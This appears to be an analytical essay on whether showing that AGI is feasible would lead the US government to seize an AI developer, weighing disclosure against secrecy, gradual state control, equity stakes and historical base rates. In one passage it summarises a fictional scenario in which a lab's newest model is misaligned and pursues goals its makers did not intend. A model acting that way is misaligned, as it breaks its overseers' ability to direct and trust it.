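# Would Revealing That AGI Is Feasible Lead a Government to Seize the Project? The Arguments and What They Mean for Disclosure and Secrecy

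## What a project can reveal, and what a government can do about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Such a system could help design weapons, break into computer networks and speed up most kinds of research, so some writers expect a government to take over the first project that shows AGI is within reach. Others think governments will settle for influencing companies that stay private. The disagreement matters well before any takeover, because a developer that expects one may hide its results, hurry, or go to officials first on its own terms.

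Suppose a company in California has a new system that can do the work of the company's own researchers. The system proposes experiments, writes the code, runs the training and interprets the results, and no customer has access to it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems this way first, because researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour and a company that automates their work pulls further ahead of its competitors. Current practice is already close to this example. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic reported its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model.

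The company now has to decide whom to tell. It could publish, brief the White House and ask for discretion, or say nothing for as long as it can. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that the public already learns of a frontier capability three to nine months after it exists, and he predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would lengthen that delay. But complete silence is no longer lawful in California, where SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. Charnock and colleagues observe that the law does not specify what a summary must include about the internal system.

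### What there is to reveal, and to whom

Some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. Kokotajlo requires a system "at least as good as the best human X'ers" at every cognitive task. Stix and colleagues quote looser definitions from the companies. Google DeepMind describes AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI describes systems generally smarter than humans. The Californian company might meet DeepMind's definition but fall far short of Kokotajlo's, so an official who hears only that a company "has AGI" learns little about what its system can do.

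Much of the argument therefore concerns feasibility, which a project can reveal before AGI exists. A project reveals feasibility when it gives outsiders good evidence that someone can build AGI soon. It can do this deliberately, through a release, publication or demonstration, or involuntarily, through a leak or incident.

A project has four kinds of information to give away:

- That the system exists.
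- What the system can do. Test scores, demonstrations and descriptions of its tasks all count as capability disclosure.
- How the company built it, meaning the code, the algorithms and the details of training.
- The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the system has learned. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the system, without knowing how its makers arrived at it.

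Method disclosure covers both the details of how a system is built and its weights. These are worth treating separately, because a rival that gets the weights has the finished system, but with only the building details, it must still pay to build one.

These kinds of disclosure may have opposite effects on the chance of a takeover. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that openness about capabilities might make nationalization (the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership) more likely, because a government could see when and where to step in. He argued that openness about science and source code might make it less likely, because more groups in more countries would be doing the work and a government would find less to take. He called the analysis tentative, and the second argument looks weaker where computing power is scarce. Bostrom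 noted that once everyone shares the algorithms, computing power becomes one of the main differences between developers, and that governments can control it to some extent. If only a handful of data centres can use a method, a government can still seize the project after the method is published.

Who learns about a project matters as much as what they learn. Rivals want to know whether to spend more, and on what. The public wants to know about danger and jobs. The developer's own government can regulate the project, buy from it or take it over, but a briefing to the White House leaves Congress and state regulators uninformed. Kokotajlo expects project leaders to exploit this by bringing the President in early, because a President who is already involved will see a later whistleblower as a traitor, while one who had not been told might shut the project down. Foreign governments mostly learn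 by spying, so a developer influences what they learn largely through how much it spends on security.

| | Rivals | The public | Own government | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A reason to invest | A reason to ask questions | A reason to look closer | A warning that they may be behind |
| Capabilities | A target to match | A basis for judging the danger | A guide to when and where to step in | A measure of the gap |
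| How it was built | A recipe | The same recipe for everyone | A check on the company's claims | A recipe |
| Weights | A working copy | A release nobody can recall | The means to test or run the system without the company | A working copy for their armies and spies |

The choice between disclosure and secrecy is separate for each cell, and companies already choose differently across cells. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos, and reported a large improvement in its hacking skills, before releasing the model. Charnock and colleagues would give the public broad summaries and keep sensitive figures for regulators, or for auditors who have signed non-disclosure agreements. For example, they would withhold from the public the share of computing power that a company uses internally, because publishing a jump in that share could push rivals to speed up. Telling the government but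 not the public is confidential disclosure. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to study them, while the weights stay secure.

The cells are not independent, however. Rivals and foreign governments can read whatever the public reads, officials leak, and anyone who pays for a product can see what it does, regardless of what its maker announces. The Future of Life Institute published a simpler division between technical information, such as code and data, and strategic information, such as goals and timelines. That division is enough for many purposes, but it is too coarse for analyzing a takeover, because a government can act on what a system does without understanding how it works.

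### From monitoring to ownership

Governments have many options short of taking a company. In rough order of strength:

1. Monitoring. Officials collect information, by rule or informally. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. The 2025 essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines something quieter, in which a couple of officials turn up at each leading company and ask, unofficially, to follow its progress.
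2. Voluntary testing. The developer lets officials try a system before release. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day channel for this, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes.
3. Pre-release approval. Officials can refuse permission to release. The June order rejected a licensing system of this kind.
4. Compelled contracts. The state requires a company to serve it ahead of other customers, as the president can under the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950.
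5. Equity stakes. The state becomes a shareholder. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported in June that Washington might do so.
6. Forced merger. The state pushes several companies into one body. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a merged body to his staff in October 2026, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed a report by The Information. In his scenario the large developers join, or work under, an organisation modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, which supplies models to member countries. Nothing in that account has a government imposing it.
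7. Ownership. The state acquires the company or its assets. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for this in October.

Seizure here means that a government takes command of a project against its owners' will, whether or not it also takes legal ownership. The Cairo Review article treats nationalization as a matter of who holds the system, who may use it, who decides on release and who has the last word, and these criteria can serve as a test of command. By that test, monitoring and voluntary testing fall well short of seizure. So does pre-release approval, which gives the state a veto over one decision and leaves the rest to the company. Compelled contracts and equity stakes usually fall short too, but a contract would count as seizure if the state used it to take over all of a developer's computing power and dictate what the developer trained. So would a stake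 that the state imposed and then used to replace the management. A merger or transfer of ownership is seizure if the owners object, but nationalization without seizure if they sell willingly.

Together, the milder measures give the government gradual control while ownership stays private, which some authors call "soft nationalization". The Cairo Review article describes soft nationalization as already under way in the United States and formal nationalization as an option for a crisis. The label causes confusion, because someone who predicts "nationalization" and means the soft kind may expect the same events as someone who denies it and means the formal kind.

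Governments can also skip steps on the list. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of an Anthropic model, days after an order that disclaimed any power of approval. Whether cooperation is voluntary also depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". According to The Cairo Review, China's leaders have even less need of formal seizure, because they can already steer private companies through licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

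### The chain of claims

The argument that revealing feasibility leads to seizure has five steps, and people who reject the conclusion often reject different steps.

1. Visible progress: outsiders, and officials in particular, can tell that AGI is close.
2. Official belief: people with authority take the evidence seriously, and not only a few analysts.
3. Will to act: having believed it, they prefer taking command to the milder options.
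4. Power to act: they have the law, the expertise and the time to do it.
5. Adjustment: developers foresee all this and change what they do.

Seizure requires all of the first four links to hold. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of seizure is about 41 per cent; at 60 per cent each, it is about 13 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone can find every step plausible and still think seizure unlikely. The odds also depend on which measure the government takes. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the president can tighten export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without a vote of Congress, whereas expropriation needs one. The fourth link is therefore more likely to hold for a threat than for a takeover.

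A developer choosing between disclosure and secrecy needs to know how much disclosure adds to the risk of seizure. Suppose a government that knows about the project has a 40 per cent chance of seizing it, and a 75 per cent chance of finding out by itself if the developer hides it. Secrecy then lowers the risk only from 40 to 30 per cent. If officials who discover a concealed project react more harshly and seize it 55 per cent of the time, the risk under secrecy is about 41 per cent, slightly worse than under disclosure. These numbers are invented, but the harsher reaction is plausible. The Cairo Review article lists a training run or a jump in capability that regulators learn of too late among the events that could push Washington towards stronger control. Whether secrecy protects a project therefore depends on what governments can find out unaided and on how they treat a company that hid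 it from them.

The fifth link, unlike the others, requires only that the developers expect seizure. They will hide their work or hurry even if they are wrong. Hiding weakens the first link, and hurrying leaves officials less time for the next three.

The main positions divide along these links:

- Those who expect a takeover think that governments will treat AGI as they treated nuclear weapons, and will insist on command once they grasp what it can do.
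- Those who doubt it think that gradual control will give the state most of what it wants at a much lower price.
- The case for secrecy is that a project nobody knows about is one that nobody can seize, copy or stop.
- The case for pre-emptive racing is that a developer should finish before a government or a rival can intervene.
- Supporters of confidential disclosure would tell the government early and bargain over the terms; Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could trade transparency for energy and better security.
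- Supporters of public capability disclosure, Kokotajlo among them, think that secrecy leaves too few people to catch mistakes and gives those few too much power.
- A last group, to which Ackerman belongs, wants the state to take the companies over, and so would count seizure as a reason in favour of disclosure.

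## The case that visible progress toward AGI would bring a state takeover

### Bostrom's prediction and Goertzel's Sputnik

The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted state takeovers in his 2014 book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field). In one chapter, he considers whether a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. If one could, no government could be indifferent to who runs it. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the chapter, Bostrom concludes that security interests will push governments to nationalize any project that might gain such a lead, though strong international institutions, if they exist by then, might take charge of it instead.

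According to the same summary, Bostrom asked whether governments and international bodies would manage to identify the most promising project. He took it as nearly given that they would want to act, but was less sure that officials would first see the evidence and believe it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked on AGI since the 1990s, read Bostrom's book as a recommendation in a review also titled *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015). He took Bostrom to favour heavy regulation and perhaps a rule that only government-approved researchers may work on advanced AI. Whether or not that reading is fair, such a recommendation is a different claim from the prediction that states will take over AGI projects. Later writers often conflate the two, but states may take projects over even if the results are terrible, and may fail to do so even if they should.

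Goertzel also coined the phrase "AGI Sputnik" for a demonstration that would win over funders, not as a theory of state takeover. In October 2010 he had a design for AGI that he believed in but very little money. In *What would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) estimated that the work would cost about $25 million in the United States, for 33 people over five years. He knew people who could afford that, but they would not pay without more confidence that it would work, and he doubted that they would read his 900-page book. He concluded that he needed a demonstration that would do for AGI what the Soviet satellite had done for space flight, perhaps an animated toddler learning in a virtual world. The entry for the term in LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* states that the analogy does not imply government funding.

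Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, defined an AGI Sputnik moment as an achievement that makes it "broadly evident to the public and policy makers" that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. They thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI research after such a moment, because some countries would continue for the benefits, diplomats would negotiate more slowly than researchers worked, and a hidden AGI project would be much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. They argued that officials could not write a workable ban earlier either, because nobody had a test to distinguish steps toward AGI from ordinary commercial AI.

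Goertzel and Pitt's reasons for doubting a ban, that the benefits would be obvious and rivals would not stop, are also reasons why a state might want AGI for itself and get involved. But they never said that it would do so by taking a project from its owners. The original Sputnik led both superpowers to fund space programmes for years, and a government impressed by an AGI demonstration could likewise fund a competitor or become the project's biggest customer. *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies* (Miller, 2026) reports that Goertzel himself argued against state ownership in June 2026, in reply to Senator Bernie Sanders.

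Goertzel's budget also shows how much the later argument depends on the high cost of modern AI. A government would struggle to take control of a project that 33 programmers could restart in Brazil for half the price.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The best-known version of the takeover argument is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he says because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. An investor in AGI gains when other people believe it is near, so his timeline deserves some suspicion. His financial interest is less likely to explain the takeover claim, since investors rarely profit when the state takes charge.

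The argument starts from Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI will arrive as soon as 2027, as Kannegieter (2024), a critic of the essay, summarises it. Aschenbrenner expects such systems to take over AI research, improve AI very quickly (an "intelligence explosion") and produce superintelligence by 2030. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claims that superintelligence will give whoever has it "a decisive economic and military advantage".

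For the government to respond as Aschenbrenner predicts, officials must believe both that AGI can be built and that superintelligence will follow within a few years. Officials who accept that AGI is feasible but expect no intelligence explosion would see an enormously valuable industry. They would want to tax it, regulate it and buy from it, but would have much less reason to take control of it.

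He expects this belief to spread in stages. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his June 2024 estimate that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming. Each new generation of models would then let anyone check a forecast against results. By 2025 or 2026, he wrote, AI would bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would be automating software engineering and other office work. Leading scientists, executives and officials would come to share the belief.

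He also expects some shocks along the way. One would be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. Another would be the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading American labs. He thinks the spying is fairly likely to be a major part of the eventual trigger, because every member of Congress would have a strong opinion about it.

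His precedents for this are the atomic bomb and Covid. Officials were slow to listen to the physicists about the bomb, then launched a crash programme. In late February 2020 he thought almost nobody was taking the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects the response to AI to be just as late, clumsy and large. Covid is good evidence that Washington can move suddenly but weaker evidence about takeovers, because the government mostly spent money and issued orders, and it bought its vaccines from private manufacturers without taking control of them.

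Aschenbrenner then gives several reasons why a start-up cannot be left holding superintelligence:

- Theft. He thinks that a private company probably cannot keep the weights of a superintelligence from a state whose spies make the theft their top priority. Good enough security would require help from the intelligence agencies, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of the researchers, and physical protection for the data centres. He suggests that this reason alone is enough to require a government project.
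- Command. Superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. The executive would not even need the employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Aschenbrenner puts no faith in the special boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves, which he says collapsed at their first test.
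- Safety. A company with a lead might want to spend some of it on checking that its systems are under control, but its competitors could simply carry on. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.
- Other countries. Someone has to assemble an alliance of democracies, defend the data centres against attack, and stop hostile states and terrorists from building superintelligence of their own. Companies can do none of this.

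These are mostly reasons why the government *ought* to step in. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, but to get there from these reasons he assumes that officials will find them as convincing as he does. He offers little support for that assumption. He writes that he is sure people in Washington will see the question of command his way, and he reports that most of his friends in San Francisco find a government project obvious once they have considered it. People who work on AI in San Francisco are not representative of the officials who would make the decision.

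The theft argument also proves less than he wants. It supports guards, vetting and classified facilities, but a government can supply all of these to a company without taking it over, as it already does for arms manufacturers. The argument about command does give a government a reason to take over, because better security doesn't change who gives the orders.

### When he expected it, and in what form

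Aschenbrenner wrote that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He put the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029. As of October 2026, it is too early to judge the forecast of a government project because the date he gave has not arrived.

He wrote that the project might be "literal nationalization", but thought it more likely that the labs would work with the Defense Department roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or that the labs, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials. After the dangerous period, companies would be free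 to sell civilian products, much as Boeing went from bombers to airliners. He pointed out that even this arrangement would give private firms an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon.

This is not seizure if the owners agree freely, but his quotation marks suggest that he expects them to agree because they have no real choice. The state would certainly take command in the joint venture he describes, which he calls functionally a project of the national security state. But a lab with an ordinary defence contract would still belong to its owners and answer to them, just as Lockheed still chooses its own leaders. The prediction covers so many arrangements that it would be hard to prove wrong. It would come true if the military employed the researchers, and he could also claim success if the Pentagon merely became the labs'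 most important customer.

For a developer deciding what to reveal, the chapter's most important claim is that the government will eventually step in and only the timing is uncertain. On that view, disclosure has little effect on whether a takeover happens and mostly determines how long officials have to prepare. Aschenbrenner wants them to have a couple of years to improve security, brief the people in charge and merge the labs. A project that hid its progress would delay the takeover, but would then face a government acting in a hurry, possibly after spies had already taken the weights. Secrecy looks much more attractive to someone who thinks a takeover can be avoided altogether.

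### The idea after 2024

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing into the mainstream an idea that people in Silicon Valley had discussed for years. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. But the Commission proposed to pay for the race through long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and did not propose taking those companies over. It also cannot commit the government to anything. Its recommendation is decent evidence that officials can take AGI seriously well before anyone has built it, but almost no evidence that they will want to take control of the work.

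*America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States, and that the national security stakes are too high to let this continue. If China does have this access, a lab that tries to keep its progress secret may hide it from the US government but not from China.

Some people who oppose a state takeover also expect governments to move toward one. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and say they have seen no credible story in which today's light regulation remains stable. One of their scenarios is a "US National Project", based on stories from Aschenbrenner and from Dario Amodei,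 Anthropic's chief executive. They rate its risks of war, loss of control over the AI and locking in a bad regime as high, so wishful thinking does not explain their forecast. Still, greater government involvement is a much weaker prediction than a takeover. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires knowing which dangerous capabilities the government will want to control alone and when those will appear, which Barnett and Scher list as an open research question.

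The 2025 essay that pictured two officials informally visiting each leading lab takes a position in between. It predicts that governments will want control of AGI to the extent that they believe in it, and that national security analysts will come to believe in it before elected politicians do. But it dismisses outright nationalization as too clumsy, especially if AGI comes soon. It suggests that informal pressure, backed by existing laws, could grow into full control when the need became clear. It leaves open whether this would happen in time.

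*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts this sort of escalation. Chinese spies steal the weights of a model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Later, a whistleblower gives the press an internal memo with evidence that the newest model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The government then expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

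The scenario therefore gives the government oversight and some control of the company, but leaves ownership unchanged. The President's advisers have already seen what OpenBrain's systems can do by the time the memo leaks, but they tighten their control in response to a theft and a public scandal. Because the scenario is fiction, it cannot show what a real White House would do. But it takes AGI as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, and its step-by-step account of the government's response stops short of a takeover at the point where he would expect one.

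### What the executives said in 2026

In early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, several technology executives publicly discussed nationalization. According to Futurism, Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, told a summit that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also rebuffed the military, the outcome would be "the nationalization of our technology". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied "Good point" on social media.

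Unlike Aschenbrenner's argument, Karp's does not require anyone to believe in superintelligence, or even in AGI. The provocations he describes are voters losing their jobs and companies refusing to supply the military, and both are obvious to the people affected. This makes a takeover easier to trigger but also easier to avoid, because companies can remove one of the two provocations by cooperating with the military. Karp has a commercial interest in recommending this, since working with the military is his company's business.

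Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project. He added that he didn't know, and that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he had wondered about the possibility of nationalization more than once. Futurism's article presents him as saying that the threat of nationalization should be expected in the long term, which goes further than the words it quotes.

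Their remarks show that the heads of leading companies treat a takeover as a real possibility. But the remarks are weak evidence of what officials intend, because none of the three speaks for the government.

### Where the argument is most exposed

Most of Aschenbrenner's premises can be true without a government takeover following. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to his essay, accepts as believable that huge increases in spending, computing power and efficiency are coming, that they will be enough for AGI that can automate all cognitive jobs, and that these capabilities will be essential to military competition. It still denies that a takeover has to follow. The United States, for example, regards fighter jets as essential but has private companies build them.

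The argument therefore depends most on officials believing the evidence in time and finding private control of the technology intolerable.

Aschenbrenner's own dates leave the government little time to act. If the mood turns in 2026 or 2027 and the intelligence explosion is under way in 2028 or 2029, Washington has between one and three years to agree on a plan, pass the money through Congress, secure the labs and merge them. He expects the same government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". Slow officials are most likely to be convinced by an AI that does the work of a whole research staff, which is harder to ignore than a forecast but would arrive later. By the time they are convinced, a company may have a system that helps it resist them. Aschenbrenner's worry that a chief executive could overthrow the government is a reason for the state to act early, but equally a reason to doubt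 that a late takeover would succeed.

The claim that officials would find private control "intolerable" is also a strong one. They might be very alarmed and still settle for a veto over releases, early access for the military and their own people on the security team. Each of these concessions would make private control easier to accept. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the nuclear arsenal is meant to rule out such arrangements, since nobody would accept a private citizen having final command of nuclear weapons, even with a government inspector in the room. But AI companies sell their systems to the public, and a government that took over a lab would have to decide what to do about its customers. Officials will find it easier to treat AI like nuclear weapons if they first encounter it as a weapon than if they have used it at work for years.

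Belief in superintelligence is also neither sufficient nor necessary for a takeover. A President could believe everything in a lab's briefing and still decide that the people who built the system are the best ones to run it, particularly if they were friendly and offered him first use of it. Another President, with no view about superintelligence, could take over a company because it had refused an order.

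## The case that a takeover is unlikely

Some people doubt that a takeover will happen because they expect the US government to be alert and strong enough to get what it wants from AI companies through inspections, contracts, export rules and shares, without taking them over. Others doubt it because they expect the government to be slow, dependent on the industry and unsure what exactly it would be taking. A developer would prepare differently for each. A strong government will have officials working inside the company whatever the company announces, while a slow one might leave it alone even after a convincing demonstration.

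### Control by degrees

The gradual-control model dates from 2024, when several governance researchers objected to picturing government control as a Manhattan Project for AI. They expect US control to grow in steps, each in response to a new national security concern. They think the government has several separate interests in AI, and policy tools for each that stop short of owning a lab.

| What the government wants | Levers | Where it has done something similar |
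|---|---|---|
| To know what the labs are building | Reports on large training runs, early access to models, officials stationed in the labs | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| To keep the technology from rivals | Vetting of customers, export rules for chips and research, security clearances, limits on where researchers may work | Arms export licences |
| To have the best military AI | Contracts, joint research, military models built with a lab | Lockheed's Skunk Works |
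| To prevent misuse and accidents | Approval of training runs, licences for risky uses, an off switch that an agency holds | Drug approval |
| To steer the company itself | Board seats, approval of executives, shares with a veto, majority stakes | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, General Motors in 2009 |

A government can use most of these levers lightly or heavily. It can ask for one board seat or all of them. It can start by making companies report how much computing power they have, then cap how much a single project may use, and finally allocate it centrally.

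The government can also combine several means of control. In one of the researchers' hypothetical scenarios, US intelligence learns in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The US government responds by funding military AI work inside the labs, requiring clearances for key researchers and restricting what they may share abroad. It also introduces permits for advanced chips and places its own representatives on the labs' boards, but shareholders still own the labs.

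Total nationalization comes last in this model because it has the greatest drawbacks and would add little for a government that already has security clearances, export rules and priority access to the best models. The researchers estimate that AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and a workforce in the tens of thousands. Google, Microsoft and Meta have integrated their AI labs with the rest of their businesses, so taking only the lab would damage what was left, and taking the whole company would be financially implausible. American policymakers also tend to credit competition between private firms for their country's lead, and would worry that a takeover meant to win the AI race might cause the country to lose it.

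The researchers imagine one full nationalization. In their scenario for 2035, a biotech start-up develops an AI technique for designing vaccines that also makes it easy to design viruses deadlier than any before. The government buys all the shares, becomes the staff's employer and bans private work on the technique. Here a demonstrated capability leads directly to a takeover, but the start-up is small enough to buy, the danger is specific, and the government wants to remove the technique from the market. This description would fit a small lab with one very alarming result much better than it fits a frontier developer that sells AI to the public.

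The model also depends on officials having time to escalate gradually. Its proponents think officials are currently much less worried about superintelligence than AI researchers are, and they expect that gap to take roughly two to five years to close. Officials would try many of the levers in that period, and would go further only if the levers failed. If AGI arrived within a year, they would not have that time, and the model is of little use for predicting what a surprised government would do.

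### What Washington has bought so far

In 2024, the researchers' list included government shareholding as a hypothetical. In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and it has since made similar deals with dozens of companies. Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted 39 deals worth $27.7 billion by the end of July 2026. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* later reported 43 deals worth about $30 billion, and an Observer article reports 49 worth $30.8 billion.

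The totals depend partly on definitions. According to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026), the Cato Institute counted 30 deals because it left out the Development Finance Corporation, a federal development bank that could already buy equity before Trump's second term. Hillman attributes six deals to that bank, so leaving it out can't fully explain the difference between the totals. But nobody disputes that the government now buys shares in companies it considers strategic, mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing.

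The terms of the Intel deal don't appear to give the government much control, although Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes the deals as bids for control, unlike the rescues of past financial crises. The government became Intel's largest shareholder, but it has no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board, according to Observer's article. It received about two-thirds of the shares at the start, according to Fortune (2026), and the rest are held in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. The deal also removed the conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let the government reclaim money or share in profits, so in some respects the government had more control over Intel under the grants.

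At US Steel, the government holds a "golden share", a special share that lets it veto certain decisions. Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* reports that the administration used it to stop the company from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. Yet the government has promised to follow management at another company where it is the biggest owner, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to who controls the company.

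An OpenAI stake would extend this practice to frontier developers. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes a source who called the talks very preliminary. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* adds that Sam Altman suggested a public investment fund that would hold 5 per cent of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. It also reports that the plan would probably need approval from Congress. OpenAI proposed the stake itself, whereas a seizure would be forced on it.

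Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* presents the offer as partly an attempt to get closer to an administration that had just asked OpenAI to delay a launch. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls small public stakes a kind of political insurance. A company may lose less by giving up some equity than it would through harsh regulation, an antitrust case or a break-up.

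Kalash also argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, though he thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He says nationalization usually begins with government stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and public computing power, all of which are now in place. He finds the same pattern outside America, for instance in India, which provides computing power to its own AI companies and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI.

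This list usefully shows how companies come to depend on governments, but it uses the word "nationalization" very broadly. Kalash recommends a passive fund with capped or suspended votes and no power over what the models produce, which would leave the company in control. He wants those limits because a government that owns part of a company may be reluctant to investigate it. Axios raises a related worry, that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to restrict a new model. A stake could therefore make a takeover less likely, since a takeover would wreck the government's own investment.

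### When enough levers add up to a takeover

People who expect a takeover reply that the gradual-control model treats AI as a normal technology. The fall in share prices and the legal trouble, which would matter a great deal to officials who saw AI as a valuable industry, would matter much less to officials who believed the next system would permanently settle the balance of power. Those officials would find a way around the obstacles, and the result would be full nationalization or something hard to tell apart from it.

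This seems right to me as far as it goes, and the heavier uses of the levers support it.

 

If the government appoints the board, approves the executives, allocates the computing power and decides who may use the models over the owners' objections, it has seized the project, even though the owners keep their shares. In its most extreme form, the gradual-control model therefore describes how a seizure would happen. It gives reasons to doubt that the change would be sudden or would transfer ownership.

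The objection's remaining claim is that officials will stop partway to a takeover. The deals of 2025 and 2026 are only weak evidence for this. The government stopped very early with Intel, but nobody thought Intel had built a superweapon.

### How often the government has controlled a new technology

The second objection is that takeover stories misjudge both governments and the technology. One test is how often the US government has been in charge of important inventions. In 2023 the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways listed important inventions since 1880, choosing kinds that might resemble AGI, and a forecaster later used the list to calculate base rates.

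The forecaster defined control as the power to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. Joint projects with private firms can meet this test, but ordinary regulation does not. Some cases get fractional scores because several groups shared the work, such as the electronic computer, which scores one-third for government control. The laser scores zero and the first synthetic virus scores one.

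| Technologies | Cases | Under US government control | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost equivalent to over $1 billion today | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The forecaster measured each project's cost as a share of GDP at the time, so that a large project in a small economy would still count as large. Training frontier AI is expensive, which is a reason to give the costly projects more weight. Counting each of them three times raises the overall rate to 31 per cent. Government control did not obviously decline over the period, though the sample is too small to rule out a decline.

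War and peace make a bigger difference. The forecaster took a public estimate that AGI had a 56 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and tried two futures:

- In the peaceful one, the next ten years have the peacetime rate of 19 per cent. Later years are peaceful 80 per cent of the time, which gives them a rate of about 22 per cent. The weighted average is 20 per cent.
- In the other, the United States and China spend the next ten years in a cold war, with a rate of 35 per cent. Later years are peaceful 70 per cent of the time and have a rate of about 24 per cent. The weighted average is 30 per cent.

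Every version therefore gives a probability between about one in five and one in three. That is well below the confidence of people who think a government project is inevitable, but it is not negligible.

Another limitation of these figures is that they record who was in charge when a technology first worked, not whether the government had taken it from someone, which is what matters to a developer. About four-fifths of the government's share comes from work done by its own employees, as in the Manhattan Project. A government that starts a project has no owners to overrule, so seizure is presumably less common than government control. But the figures leave out any government that stepped in after the technology worked, which is a real possibility for AGI.

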